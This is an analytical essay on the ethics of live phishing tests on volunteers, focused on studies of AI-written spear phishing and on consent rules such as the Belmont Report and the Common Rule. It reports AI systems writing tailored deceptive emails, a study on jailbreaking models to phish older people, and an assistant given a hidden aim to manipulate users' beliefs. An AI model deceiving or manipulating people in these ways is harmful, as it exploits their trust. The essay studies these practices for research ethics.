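# The ethics of realistic social-engineering tests on people who have agreed to be targets

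## What these tests are and which research rules apply to them

Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating people into revealing information or taking an action. In a realistic social-engineering test, researchers try to trick research volunteers, usually with a fake email, to find out how often the trick works. In newer tests, an artificial intelligence (AI) system writes the messages.

Suppose a retired teacher signs up for a study of email habits. An AI system searches for public information about her, finds the choir she sings in, and writes her a message about a change to the rehearsal schedule, with a link. When she clicks the link, it opens a harmless page and the researchers record the click. She agreed to take part in a study, but nobody told her it would include an attempt to fool her. The main ethical question about these tests is whether her agreement covers what the researchers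 did.

### Phishing and how researchers measure it

Phishing is social engineering by a message made to look as if it comes from a trustworthy sender, such as a bank or a colleague. Criminals use it to get passwords, card numbers and money. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, like the choir message, and vishing is phishing by voice call. The usual measure of success is the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. Researchers can collect it without taking anything from anyone, but it is crude because some people click out of curiosity, some security software opens links automatically, and someone who clicks may not go on to enter a password.

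Criminals used to have to spend time tailoring a message to each victim. An AI system can do the background research and writing in bulk, so evaluators include phishing in capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do. The easy way to test phishing is to have the system write messages and a second model grade them. This deceives nobody, but it yields only a model's rating of how persuasive the text is. Whether someone working through a full inbox clicks may depend on the time of day, whether they are expecting a parcel, and whether the sender's name seems familiar. Model grades might track click rates well, but checking this requires collecting click rates from people.

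Researchers can study phishing without deceiving anyone. Salah El-Din (2012), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive! Ethical Questions in Phishing Research*, compared three designs. Surveys and interviews miss attacks that victims never noticed or are too embarrassed to report, and they include ordinary card fraud that people mistake for phishing. In laboratory studies, participants judge which messages in a set are fake. They are looking for fakes and know that nothing of theirs is at stake, whereas people usually encounter phishing while busy with something else. In field studies, researchers simulate an attack in people's normal surroundings and observe the response. Salah El-Din rates this design the most realistic, but also the most complicated ethically and legally.

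A live test is a field study that reaches people through their own inbox, phone or chat account. The hard ethical questions mostly concern live tests on volunteer targets, people who agreed to take part in a study and then receive deceptive messages.

### The principles behind the rules

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in April 1979. The commission had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee study, whose researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men to observe how syphilis progressed. The report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts online as *Read the Belmont Report*, names three principles.

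Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. The commission held that researchers fail to show this respect when they withhold information someone needs for a considered judgement, unless they have compelling reasons. Beneficence is the obligation to avoid harm and to get as much benefit for as little harm as possible. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it, and here the commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate. That warning is hard to apply to phishing research, which studies how easily people are manipulated. A researcher might have a good reason to recruit older people with little online experience, and the commission allowed this where the choice relates directly to the problem being studied.

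The commission also wrote a short passage on studies that full disclosure would spoil, which matters more for phishing tests than the principles do. Researchers may leave something out only if the omission is truly necessary to the goals of the research, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for sharing the results and, where appropriate, for debriefing participants. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did to them and why. Researchers may never hide risks to get people to sign up, and they must answer direct questions truthfully. So if the retired teacher asks at sign-up whether anyone is going to send her fake emails, the researchers must tell her the truth, even if that spoils the data. The commission also told researchers to distinguish cases where disclosure would destroy a study from cases where it would only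 inconvenience the investigator.

Salah El-Din quotes several sentences from this passage, omits the three conditions, and concludes that phishing research is among the studies that require deception. This conclusion is too quick, because necessity is one of the conditions, and a researcher has to show it for the particular study, given its aims.

The commission wrote for biomedical and behavioural research. A working group with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security later adapted its principles to computing. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) keeps all three principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under this principle, researchers should find out which laws apply to their work, be open about their methods and results, and be accountable for what they do. The report lists laws that may be relevant, including those on bulk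 email, fraudulent deception and phishing itself, so a simulated attack may need review by a lawyer as well as an ethicist. The report also extends respect for persons to people who are not targets of the research but are affected by it. A test email sent in a bank's name affects the bank, which has not agreed to the test.

Dittrich and colleagues single out phishing as a case that complicates weighing benefit against harm, because a study may combine deception with a waiver of consent, which allows researchers to study people without their individual informed consent. The researchers may also ask to skip the debriefing, arguing that people would suffer more from learning that researchers had deceived them than from a malicious attack. An ethics board, which reviews research on people before it starts, must weigh that argument against the value of the knowledge.

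### What the US regulation requires

The Common Rule is the federal policy that turned the Belmont principles into regulation. It covers research on people that federal departments or agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, so a company that tests its own model with its own money may fall outside it. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction, and interaction includes communication. A phishing test in which investigators email people and analyse whether they click fits both definitions. If the policy covers the study, it goes to an ethics board, called an institutional review board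 (IRB) in the United States.

Section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) contains the requirements for informed consent. Researchers must obtain consent before they involve anyone. They must give people a real opportunity to think it over, keep pressure to a minimum, use language people can understand, and begin with the information most likely to help someone decide. They must provide whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. There is also a list of specific items:

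- that the study is research, with its purposes, its expected length and its procedures
- any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts, and any benefits
- how far the researchers will keep records confidential, and what may happen later to identifiable information
- whom to contact with questions
- that taking part is voluntary, and that people can refuse or stop without penalty

A few other items, such as alternative treatments, matter mainly in medicine. A consent form that describes a study of deception as a "study of email habits" does not adequately disclose the study's purposes or procedures, or arguably its discomforts.

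An IRB can still approve such a study, quite apart from an exemption for some studies whose subjects agree in advance to deception. The board may waive consent altogether, or alter it by omitting or changing some of the listed items. Either way, it must find and document that the study meets five conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration.
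3. If the research uses identifiable private information or identifiable biological specimens, researchers could not practicably do it with the identities removed.
4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects or their legal representatives will receive additional pertinent information after they have taken part.

The condition about identifiable information is newer than the other four, which were the only ones Dittrich and colleagues listed in 2012. It matters for spear phishing because researchers need to know who a person is to tailor a message to them, though they can remove names from the results after sending the messages. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs US legislators, described the waiver as current policy.

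Much depends on whether a study counts as minimal risk. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, it does if the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate is no greater, in probability or size, than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition does not settle whether a board should compare daily life with receiving a simulated phishing email or with falling for one. People with email accounts get real phishing emails all the time, so receiving a simulated one seems to meet the definition. Dittrich and colleagues push boards toward this conclusion when they call for judging risks against what people experience in normal use of technology. But falling for a phishing email, and then hearing from a university that you did, is not part of most people's ordinary week.

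The regulation's text also creates a problem for partial disclosure, in which people consent to a study whose description omits or misstates the fact that researchers will send phishing messages. A board that alters consent may drop listed items such as purposes and procedures, but it must keep the general requirements, which include giving people the information a reasonable person would want. If a reasonable person would want to know that researchers plan to trick them, the board cannot use an alteration to approve leaving that out. It can use a full waiver, which covers the general requirements too. Read literally, the regulation may therefore make it easier to approve a study that asks for no consent than one that asks for consent on an incomplete description, which is odd for a rule meant to protect choice. A board could avoid this result by deciding that a reasonable volunteer can do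 without the missing fact, or by granting a waiver and treating the consent form as an extra, but neither would make the volunteer better informed.

### Professional codes and rules outside the United States

Psychologists have obligations of their own. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code, in the version effective from January 2017, has three parts:

- Psychologists may not run a deceptive study unless its significant expected scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception and no effective alternative without deception is feasible.
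- They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
- They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and they must let people withdraw their data.

The outer limit on timing helps phishing researchers who send messages over several weeks to people who know one another. Debriefing one volunteer early could tip off the others, so the standard lets researchers wait until they have collected responses to the last message. The code is under revision, and the convention programme in APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* listed a session on the current draft for August 2026.

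Canada's national policy on research with humans, the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022), goes further than the American texts in one respect. Under Article 3.7A, an ethics board may approve an alteration to consent on conditions much like the American ones: the risk is minimal, participants' welfare is unlikely to suffer, researchers cannot properly address the question with prior consent, they state precisely what they are altering, and their debriefing plan meets the policy's standards. Inconvenience does not make prior consent impracticable. The policy gives the example of a study of what makes people return a dropped wallet, which would not work if researchers first pointed out the observer and the accomplice who dropped it.

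The Canadian policy states explicitly what the American waiver conditions only imply, that researchers must use a design with full or fuller disclosure if it can achieve the aims of the research. This rule is demanding for phishing studies, because a researcher who could get usable click rates from people who had agreed to some unspecified deception would have to mention deception when seeking consent. Government of Canada guidance also requires researchers to debrief participants and to let them refuse consent afterwards and withdraw their data, whenever these steps are possible, practicable and appropriate.

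The British Psychological Society's code, as the University of St Andrews quotes it, treats deception as inappropriate if participants are likely to respond with discomfort, anger or objections when they learn of it. Researchers can check this at least partly by asking people, but it is less clear how many participants would have to react this way to rule a study out.

### The conflict and four answers to it

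The Belmont passage, the American waiver, the psychologists' standard and the Canadian policy all allow deception only if researchers could not do without it. Whether they could depends on whether people behave differently when they know what is coming. Salah El-Din holds that people change their behaviour when they know they are being monitored, and a volunteer who expects a phishing email will probably look harder at every link. Researchers have to measure how much harder, and for how many days. Until they do, the conflict remains, because full disclosure protects the volunteer's choice but may change the behaviour the researchers want to observe.

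Researchers have answered it in four main ways. One is authorised deception, in which researchers tell people before they consent that they will be misled about some part of the study, but not which part.

| Answer | What the individual agrees to | Does a live deceptive message arrive? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial disclosure | A study whose description omits or misstates the phishing | Yes, without warning | The person agreed to less than what happens |
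| Authorised deception | A study that will mislead them in some unspecified way | Yes, after a general warning | The warning may make people more careful, and they still do not know what they are accepting |
| Full disclosure without a live attack | Judging or discussing messages that they know belong to a test | No | Behaviour may differ from behaviour in an ordinary inbox |
| Permission from an institution | Nothing; an employer or university agrees instead | Yes, usually without warning | The person who receives the message never had a choice |

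## Recruiting volunteers without mentioning phishing and telling them afterwards

Some researchers think they may give volunteers an incomplete description of a study when recruiting them, as long as an ethics board approves the plan and they debrief people afterwards. Two recent live tests of AI-written phishing, which recruited people at universities and older people in California respectively, worked roughly this way. Fred Heiding, who studies phishing at Harvard, helped run both.

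### The university study

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system could run a spear phishing campaign as well as human experts. They recruited participants through flyers on and around university campuses and messages to university email lists, offering a $5 gift card or a $5 donation to charity. The 101 people who joined filled in a short survey about their affiliation and field of work.

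In the survey, the researchers described the study in some detail. They said they would use the background information to send "targeted marketing emails", but did not say that the emails would be phishing or that they would record who clicked. They then divided the volunteers at random into four groups of about 25.

| Group | What arrived | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An advertisement for a $320 research workshop, adapted from real spam | 12% |
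| Human experts | An invitation to become a research assistant, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | An email that an AI system wrote for that person after searching the web for information about them | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, except that researchers could correct the search or the wording | 56% |

About 44 people clicked, judging by the click rates, which are rough because the groups were so small. The link opened a survey with information about the study, where the researchers asked why people had clicked and whether anything had looked suspicious. People who had not clicked got the same questions about a week after the email. In both AI groups, about 40% of those who answered said the personal details had made them trust the message. One volunteer, who mentioned looking for a job and having a background in biomechanics, had been considering an offer that the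 researchers, or their AI system, had made up.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues gave more detail on the ethics when they published the study in a journal in February 2026 as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They had also withheld the fact that they would use false sender addresses, and had decided on the deception together with the ethics board. At the end, they gave every participant a full briefing on the click tracking, the kinds of email they were comparing, and how public information can expose a person to attack. They also told participants that there is nothing bad about having clicked, because opening links is a natural part of being online.

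### The study of older volunteers

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 people in California, some from a large community for older people in the south of the state and the others from a seniors' computer club in the north. The volunteers agreed to take part in "a behavioral study on emails". Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters, which published an investigation from the same project, *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. Reuters adds that the volunteers were unpaid and had agreed to receive several emails.

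A reporter helped recruit the volunteers. Reporters also read dozens of AI-written emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. One email offered free coffee at a charity event. Another invited older people to join a discount programme for groceries and household services.

Each volunteer received between one and three messages, 268 in all, and twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link. Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", which is a strong word, since the link took them straight to a page that explained they had taken part in a study and asked some follow-up questions. Nobody took money or bank details from them.

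Several of those who clicked then agreed to interviews. An 85-year-old retired physician could not explain why he had clicked on the discount offer, since he did not really need a discount. He also said he had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, and that his bank had blocked the charge. The interviewees gave better-informed consent to the interviews than to the study, because by then they knew what the researchers had done.

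### The case for leaving the phishing out

Heiding and colleagues argue that calling the emails phishing and mentioning the click tracking would have made participants suspicious and skewed the results. They also point out that people pay more attention when asked to look for something suspicious than when they go through their inbox on a normal workday. Criminals don't warn their targets, so if a study is meant to measure how well an AI system deceives people who are thinking about something else, warning participants may make the system seem less effective than it is.

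Other researchers have avoided the problem by having people rate messages instead. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) took this approach on the ground that direct measurement on targeted individuals "raises substantial ethical concerns". But people concentrate on a message when they rate it, so ratings have the same weakness as laboratory studies.

The links were also harmless. Every email in the university study, including those the researchers first tried out on themselves, contained a single link to the researchers' own survey. A volunteer who clicked lost a few minutes. Most people with an email account receive messages that could do them far more harm, from senders who will never explain the deception.

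The researchers also claim that participants benefited. Heiding and colleagues gave all participants an extensive description of phishing, advice on protecting themselves and cleaning up their digital footprint, and the option of a copy of the article. Several participants wrote to say that they had enjoyed the study or felt more secure after it, and none wrote to criticise it. Heiding and Lermen likewise report that several of the older volunteers appreciated what they had learned, although this does not show that they would be harder to fool later.

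A defender could add that these people chose to join research and knew that they would receive emails. The university volunteers also knew that the researchers would use their details. Employees usually have no say in whether their company allows a phishing test.

This is a good case on harm but a weaker one on necessity, which the Belmont commission made a condition of any incomplete disclosure. Neither study included a warned group, so neither shows how much a warning would have changed the results. Heiding and Lermen suspect that even their brief description had an effect, because their volunteers knew that the study was about emails and received several within a few days. Heiding and Lermen accepted some loss of realism so that people would know they were in a study. They needed to explain why they did not accept more by also mentioning phishing, but they give no reason.

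### What the volunteers had agreed to

The table compares what the researchers did with what they had told each group. The published accounts give only the short description that the older volunteers received, so "no" in the last column means that this description does not cover the point.

| What the researchers did | Had they told the university volunteers? | Had they told the older volunteers? |
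|---|---|---|
| Sent emails as part of a study | Yes | Yes |
| Used sign-up answers to tailor the emails | Yes | Did not apply, as the emails followed templates |
| Wrote in the name of invented senders | No | No |
| Made offers that did not exist | No, they had spoken of marketing | No |
| Tried to trick people into clicking | No | No |
| Recorded who clicked | No | No, beyond calling the study "behavioral" |

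Ethics boards often distinguish between leaving something out and saying something false. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* defines deception as purposefully leading participants to believe something untrue about the research. Psychologists have generally found active deception harder to justify than silence, according to *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?*, a paper on whether designers may study people without telling them. One reason is that deception can make people distrust the whole profession, including researchers who had nothing to do with the study.

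The description "a behavioral study on emails" is true but leaves out nearly everything. "Targeted marketing emails" is closer to false, because only the control group's email, which advertised a workshop, resembled marketing. The other three groups got offers of research work or collaboration from people who did not exist. Heiding and colleagues accurately call their approach deception.

They remark that only the sender's intentions separate a good phishing email from a legitimate one. This could help to defend the word "marketing", since the messages looked much like marketing and the people who sent them meant no harm. But the volunteers were wrong about the sender's intentions. Someone who expects marketing expects a sender who wants to sell her something, not one who wants to find out whether she can be fooled.

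Still, the university volunteers learned more from their description, even though it was less truthful. They could at least foresee messages that drew on their own details, while the older volunteers could have expected almost anything, including a questionnaire about how often they check their inbox. Simply ranking omissions above false statements would therefore reward vagueness. Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* offers a better test, under which the board considers how far the deception or omission interferes with a person's ability to give fully informed consent. The two studies are similar by that test because both left out the same central fact. The study of older people also involved false statements, despite its silence at sign-up, because every phishing email was one.

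Agreeing to take part in a study is also different from agreeing to be attacked in it. Someone who joins a study of how people carry their wallets has not agreed to let a researcher pick her pocket, even if he gives the wallet back. Clicking a link is much less serious than having a wallet taken, and the volunteers had agreed to receive emails, which covers most of what happened to most of them. For the 96 older volunteers who did not click, the study amounted to a few junk emails. The gap between what people agreed to and what they got was widest for the other 12, who were the easiest to deceive. They made a mistake, and a web page then told them that researchers had been watching for it, which "a study on emails" does not describe.

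### Would they have agreed if they had known?

Neither team reports asking volunteers whether they would have agreed to take part had they known about the phishing, so nobody knows. There are reasons to think that many would have. The risk was small, members of a computer club may well be curious about scams, and some of those who clicked were willing to discuss it with a reporter. The retired physician had nearly lost money to a real scam less than a year earlier, and only he could say whether a simulated one would have been welcome practice or an unpleasant reminder.

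The positive feedback is weaker evidence than it seems, because it came from people who chose to write in after learning that the links were safe. People can also be glad afterwards without having been willing beforehand, just as someone can enjoy a surprise party after asking not to have one.

The lack of complaints is weak evidence too. Participants would have had to complain to the people who had just fooled them. In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues note that only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, meaning they clicked or claimed their gift card or donation within a week. The researchers suggest that some of the others may not check their email regularly. If the debriefing also came by email, some of those 41 people may never have read it, in which case their silence is not evidence that they had no objection.

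In *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (2024), the philosopher Sungwoo Um calls this problem opaqueness, because a researcher cannot see whether a person is willing without asking, and in deceptive research asking reveals the deception. One reply, which Um takes from the bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller, is that boards should allow deception only about matters that would not affect people's willingness to take part. The argument that naming the phishing would make people suspicious does not show that the deception meets this test. It concerns how volunteers would read their email, and a person can be happy to join a phishing study and still be on guard during it.

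Um does not think that the test is enough. Even if the researchers reasonably expect that nobody will mind, one participant may later say that she would never have joined. The researchers cannot answer that most people would not object, because she was the one they deceived. Um is right about her, but a board has to decide in advance and can only work with expectations, so it matters a good deal whether those expectations rest on evidence or on a guess.

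The evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers could describe the full plan to a separate group from the same campuses or clubs and count how many would sign up. They could also ask the participants themselves afterwards. Heiding and colleagues already sent everyone questions about why they had or had not clicked, and could easily have added one about whether they would have joined had they known the plan. The answers would have come too late for those volunteers but would have given the next board reviewing such a proposal some evidence.

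### What approval by a board can settle

The board of the main authors' institution, which they do not name, approved the university study, and Reuters reports that Harvard's Committee on the Use of Human Subjects approved the study of older people. Approval has value because people outside the team looked at the plan, and in the university study they discussed the deception itself. A board can judge whether the links are safe, whether the researchers collect more personal data than they need, and whether there is a good reason to recruit older people in particular.

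A review board cannot make a volunteer's choice for her. According to Radford University's *Deception in Research* (2024), researchers who use deception or incomplete disclosure do not obtain fully informed consent before people take part. The board permits them to go ahead without it. That permission may be justified, but it is not consent, and a sentence such as "all participants gave informed consent" blurs the two. Heiding and Lermen write that their volunteers provided informed consent before enrolling, but the volunteers had consented only to what they had been told about.

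The researchers do not publish the review boards' reasoning or report whether each board altered the consent requirements, waived them or found the study exempt. Readers therefore cannot tell how the boards decided it was necessary to recruit volunteers without mentioning phishing.

Another board might have decided differently. The Belmont commission ruled out undisclosed risks that are more than minimal, whereas Brown University allows no undisclosed risks. If embarrassment at being fooled counts as a risk, a study that never mentions phishing will have trouble meeting Brown's condition. The commission also thought that a volunteer might want to know considerably more than a patient would, because she takes risks she doesn't need to take. In the Belmont Report, it proposed judging disclosure by what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know to decide. Such a volunteer would very likely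 want to know that the emails were meant to trick her.

The same could be true of the reporters' role. Heiding and Lermen disclose it to their readers, but they do not report whether the volunteers knew at sign-up that a news agency was involved.

### What debriefing can and cannot do

Um quotes a list of four things debriefing should do: correct the false beliefs, deal with any distress, justify the deception to the people deceived, and give them back some control by letting them withdraw their data. The university researchers corrected the false beliefs well and addressed distress by reassuring people about clicking. The study of older people has a larger gap. Those who clicked learned the truth at once, but Heiding and Lermen do not report debriefing the 96 who did not click. They may have done it without reporting it. If not, most of their volunteers received fake offers and the researchers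 never told them the offers were fake.

Neither team reports offering to delete anyone's data, and Heiding and colleagues' list of what their briefing contained does not include an offer to withdraw it. The psychologists' ethics code requires that offer. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* lists the chance to withdraw data as part of a debriefing, while UNC's *Research Involving Deception or Withholding of Information* (2025) lets the board require it. Neither team reports how many people read the descriptions and declined, how many asked at sign-up what the emails would contain, or how many wanted their results removed. The only figure of this kind is the journal version's statement that nobody complained, and Heiding and Lermen give no equivalent.

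Um's main objection would apply even if the debriefing had been perfect, because nobody can consent to a deception that has already happened. A participant who learns the truth can understand, forgive or put up with the deception, but she can no longer refuse. Withdrawing her data removes her click from the results, but she has still taken part. Um thinks payment does not help, because a benefit may make up for a harm without cancelling a wrong. The same would be true of free lessons in online safety. An apology does not help much either when the researchers planned it along with the deception and would do the same again.

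This argument does not rule out partial disclosure. Um grants that valuable research may sometimes justify deception all things considered, and knowing how well AI systems can deceive people is valuable. But the argument means that the researchers cannot defend their studies by saying that the volunteers consented and debriefing filled in the rest. They have to admit that they went ahead without consent to the phishing, and argue that the knowledge was worth having, the harm was small and no more open method would have worked. For these two studies, the claim about harm is believable, but the claim about more open methods is untested.

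The Belmont commission thought that in many cases researchers need only tell people that some features of the study will not be revealed until the end. Neither team reports telling its volunteers this, though both could have done so without mentioning phishing.

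## Telling volunteers in advance that they will be deceived

The older volunteers in California knew only that they had joined "a behavioral study on emails". If the consent form had also said that the researchers had deliberately misdescribed part of the study and would explain it at the end, the volunteers still would not have known about the phishing, but they could have decided whether to join a study that involved deception.

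Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, proposed asking people to consent to the use of deception without telling them what it concerns. He called this "second order consent" and developed the idea with Franklin Miller in *Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (2004). Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, published model wording for what they call authorised deception.

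### The proposal and the reasons for it

Miller and colleagues had in mind experiments that separate a drug's effects from the effects of people's expectations. Researchers give some people a placebo and tell them it is the drug, and give others the drug and tell them it is a placebo. This is lying, as in phishing tests. In an ordinary drug trial, researchers only withhold which one each participant is getting, and participants know it could be either.

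The model notice says that the investigators have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and that valid results depend on this. It also says that an independent ethics committee has found the form accurate about the major risks and benefits, and that the investigators will explain the misdescribed parts at the end. The assurance about risks limits what researchers can hide. If people in a phishing study may feel embarrassed when they learn that they clicked, researchers who use this notice have to mention embarrassment on the form, even if they don't explain what might cause it.

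The main reason to tell volunteers that they will be deceived is to respect their choices. Some people object to deception on any subject, and they cannot act on that objection if researchers hide the deception. Hiding it may also bring in people who would otherwise have refused. Miller and colleagues point out that the American psychologists' ethics code does not address this. The code requires debriefing, but they hold, like Um, that debriefing does not undo the wrong.

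Miller and colleagues also worry that people who learn researchers deceived them may be less willing to join later studies, and that patients may stop believing their doctors. A volunteer in a phishing test may be better off trusting her email a little less, but not if she also stops trusting the university that recruited her. Miller and colleagues add that lying regularly may be bad for researchers' character.

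They do not think the notice alone justifies a study. An ethics board must still find that the deception is necessary and the research valuable enough, and the researchers must still debrief participants.

### Does the notice change who joins or what they do?

People who expect deception may behave differently, but Miller and colleagues review two early experiments that found no such effect. In 1974, Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks, which never came. Students who had been told beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception were as anxious as the rest, as measured by self-report, pulse and breathing. But that general warning is very different from telling people that the experiment they are in involves deception.

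In 1986, Wiener and Erker tested something closer to the real proposal. They asked 68 psychology students to judge responsibility for a rape from actual trial transcripts, and told some of them the wrong verdict. Half the students had signed a form that said they might be purposefully misinformed, and their judgements did not differ from the other half's. As Miller and colleagues note, psychology students may expect deception anyway, so the unwarned group may have been on guard too.

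Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested the model notice. They told 40 people, mostly students, that the study was testing a new anaesthetic cream, which was really a moisturiser. They applied painful heat to each person's arm and secretly turned it down where they had put the "anaesthetic", so the cream seemed to work. Then they heated the areas under the "anaesthetic" and a control cream equally and compared the pain ratings. Half the participants had read the notice and heard the experimenter repeat it.

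| | Warned (20 people) | Not warned (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Declined after reading the form | 0 | 0 |
| Asked to remove their data afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Average placebo effect, on a 0–10 pain scale | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| Wondered whether the cream was a real drug | 9 | 7 |

The difference in the placebo effect was not statistically significant, but with 20 people in each group, only a large difference would have been. Given the spread of the ratings, the notice could plausibly have done anything from shrinking the placebo effect by about 1.6 points to enlarging it by about 0.9. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that a warning halves the placebo effect.

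The results on preferences are more informative. Of the 20 people who had read the notice, 13 clearly preferred having been told, and seven of those said they would otherwise have felt angry, disappointed, cheated or something similar. Most had been curious when they read the notice, though 30% also reported some anxiety. Of the 20 people who had not been warned, only three said they would rather have known. Martin and Katz suggest that the others may have played down their feelings in front of the experimenter who had just deceived them. It is also possible that people tend to approve of whichever procedure they went through.

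None of these experiments measured whether people can spot a deception. A notice that does no harm to a placebo study could still lower click rates in a phishing test, because someone who suspects that an email is fake will probably not click, while a volunteer who doubts a placebo cream still feels the heat. A general notice that never mentions email might lower click rates only slightly.

There is also little evidence on whether a notice reduces enrolment. Miller and colleagues cite one clinical study whose researchers told patients they were withholding details of its purpose and found no substantial effect on enrolment. Miller and colleagues also argue that if a notice did drive people away, this would show that those people did not want to be deceived, and would cast doubt on deceiving them without notice. That is a good answer to a researcher who wants to drop the notice because it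 makes recruitment harder.

### The American exemption for benign interventions

Under section 46.104(d)(3) of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Common Rule exempts low-risk studies called "benign behavioral interventions" from most of its requirements when the subjects are adults. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* quotes the condition for deceiving subjects about the nature or purposes of the research. The exemption covers such deception only if subjects authorise it in advance, after researchers tell them that they will be unaware of the nature or purposes of the research, or misled about them.

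SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) explains the reasoning behind the exemption. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department on research with people, argues that full review would add little protection because the risk is low and getting people's agreement in advance respects their autonomy. In a qualifying example from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB, 2019), people agree to take part in a study after hearing that it includes deception, and researchers randomly assign them to one of two common tipping policies.

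A live phishing test may not qualify, even if every volunteer has agreed to deception. The intervention must be brief, harmless and painless, with no significant lasting harm, and the researchers must have no reason to think that subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. A single email with a harmless link might pass, but several emails spread over weeks are hard to call brief. Embarrassment is even harder to rule out. Heiding and colleagues reassured their volunteers about clicking, presumably because they expected some to need reassurance.

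The exemption also covers only data that researchers collect through spoken or written responses, including data entry, or through audiovisual recording. A board could reasonably read this to include or exclude a server's record that someone opened a link.

An ethics board must review a test outside the exemption, and it may waive or alter consent without requiring that people be told in advance about the deception. The Common Rule therefore requires a warning in the mildest deceptive studies but lets a board approve studies without one when they are too long or too embarrassing to be exempt. A board can still require the warning, and it has more reason to do so for these studies than for the tipping study.

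### How the term has drifted

Wendler and Miller's proposal, authorised deception, requires researchers to tell volunteers that they will be misled. Later researchers have used the term more loosely. In a 2018 experiment at the University of Tübingen, *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, the researchers told some people in the control group that they were getting effective training, and told some people who got the training that they were controls. They call this authorised deception, but they had warned participants only that they might be "incompletely informed", which describes withholding information rather than giving false information.

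In a more recent example, *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied whether a chatbot with a hidden aim can change what people believe. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to talk to an AI assistant about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, they told the assistant to pursue a harmful aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the conversation, and the average rating moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the assistant had a harmful aim.

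According to the ethics statement, a review board approved the study, and the researchers "treated the study as involving authorized deception". In the consent form, which they publish in full, they told participants that "we will not describe all study details up front" and promised an explanation at the end. They also mentioned that some content might involve "mild persuasive language", but did not say that the assistant might have a hidden aim or that anyone would mislead participants.

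| What researchers told people beforehand | Where | What a careful reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists occasionally use deception | Holmes and Bennett | Deception is possible, but perhaps not here |
| The form leaves out some details until the end | Shen and colleagues | Something is missing |
| They might be incompletely informed | *Mental Training for Better Achievement* | Something may be missing |
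| They might be purposefully misinformed | Wiener and Erker | Something may be false |
| The investigators have intentionally misdescribed part of the study | Miller and colleagues | Something is false |

Shen and colleagues still told their participants more than either phishing team in the previous section reports telling theirs, and afterwards they revealed the hidden aim and let people withdraw their data. The objection is to their calling this "authorised deception". In Wendler and Miller's sense of the term, the volunteer authorises the deception, and an ethics board cannot do it for her. Researchers who simulated a romance scam have used the term too, so readers who come across it need to check the consent form to see whether participants agreed to be deceived.

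University rules may encourage the drift. For many studies, Brown University accepts a statement that some portions "will not be explained until the study has ended" as agreement to either deception or incomplete disclosure. The federal exemption is similarly loose, since researchers need only tell people that they will be "unaware" of the purposes.

### Is a general agreement too vague?

Even the full notice leaves a lot out. If the retired teacher reads that a study of email habits misdescribes "certain aspects", she may assume the researchers are hiding their hypothesis. She is unlikely to guess that an AI system will read about her choir and email her about a rehearsal. Wendler and Miller reply that participants never know everything about any study. That is true, but most of what they don't know wouldn't change their minds about taking part, whereas knowing about the choir email might.

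Um finds authorised deception promising but thinks that this kind of "global" consent is not enough for honesty. He suggests two ways to make it more specific, one of which is to name the domain of the deception. Poker players, for example, consent to bluffing about cards but not to hiding an ace up a sleeve. In a phishing study, researchers could similarly tell people that they may be deceived about who sent a message and why, but not about what the researchers do with their data.

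Um's other suggestion is to list the possibilities without revealing which one applies, as drug researchers do when they tell everyone that the pill may be active or may be sugar. Researchers running a phishing study could tell volunteers that they will get either simulated phishing or harmless newsletters over the coming months. Anyone unwilling to receive the phishing can decline, and those who join cannot be sure there is anything to look out for.

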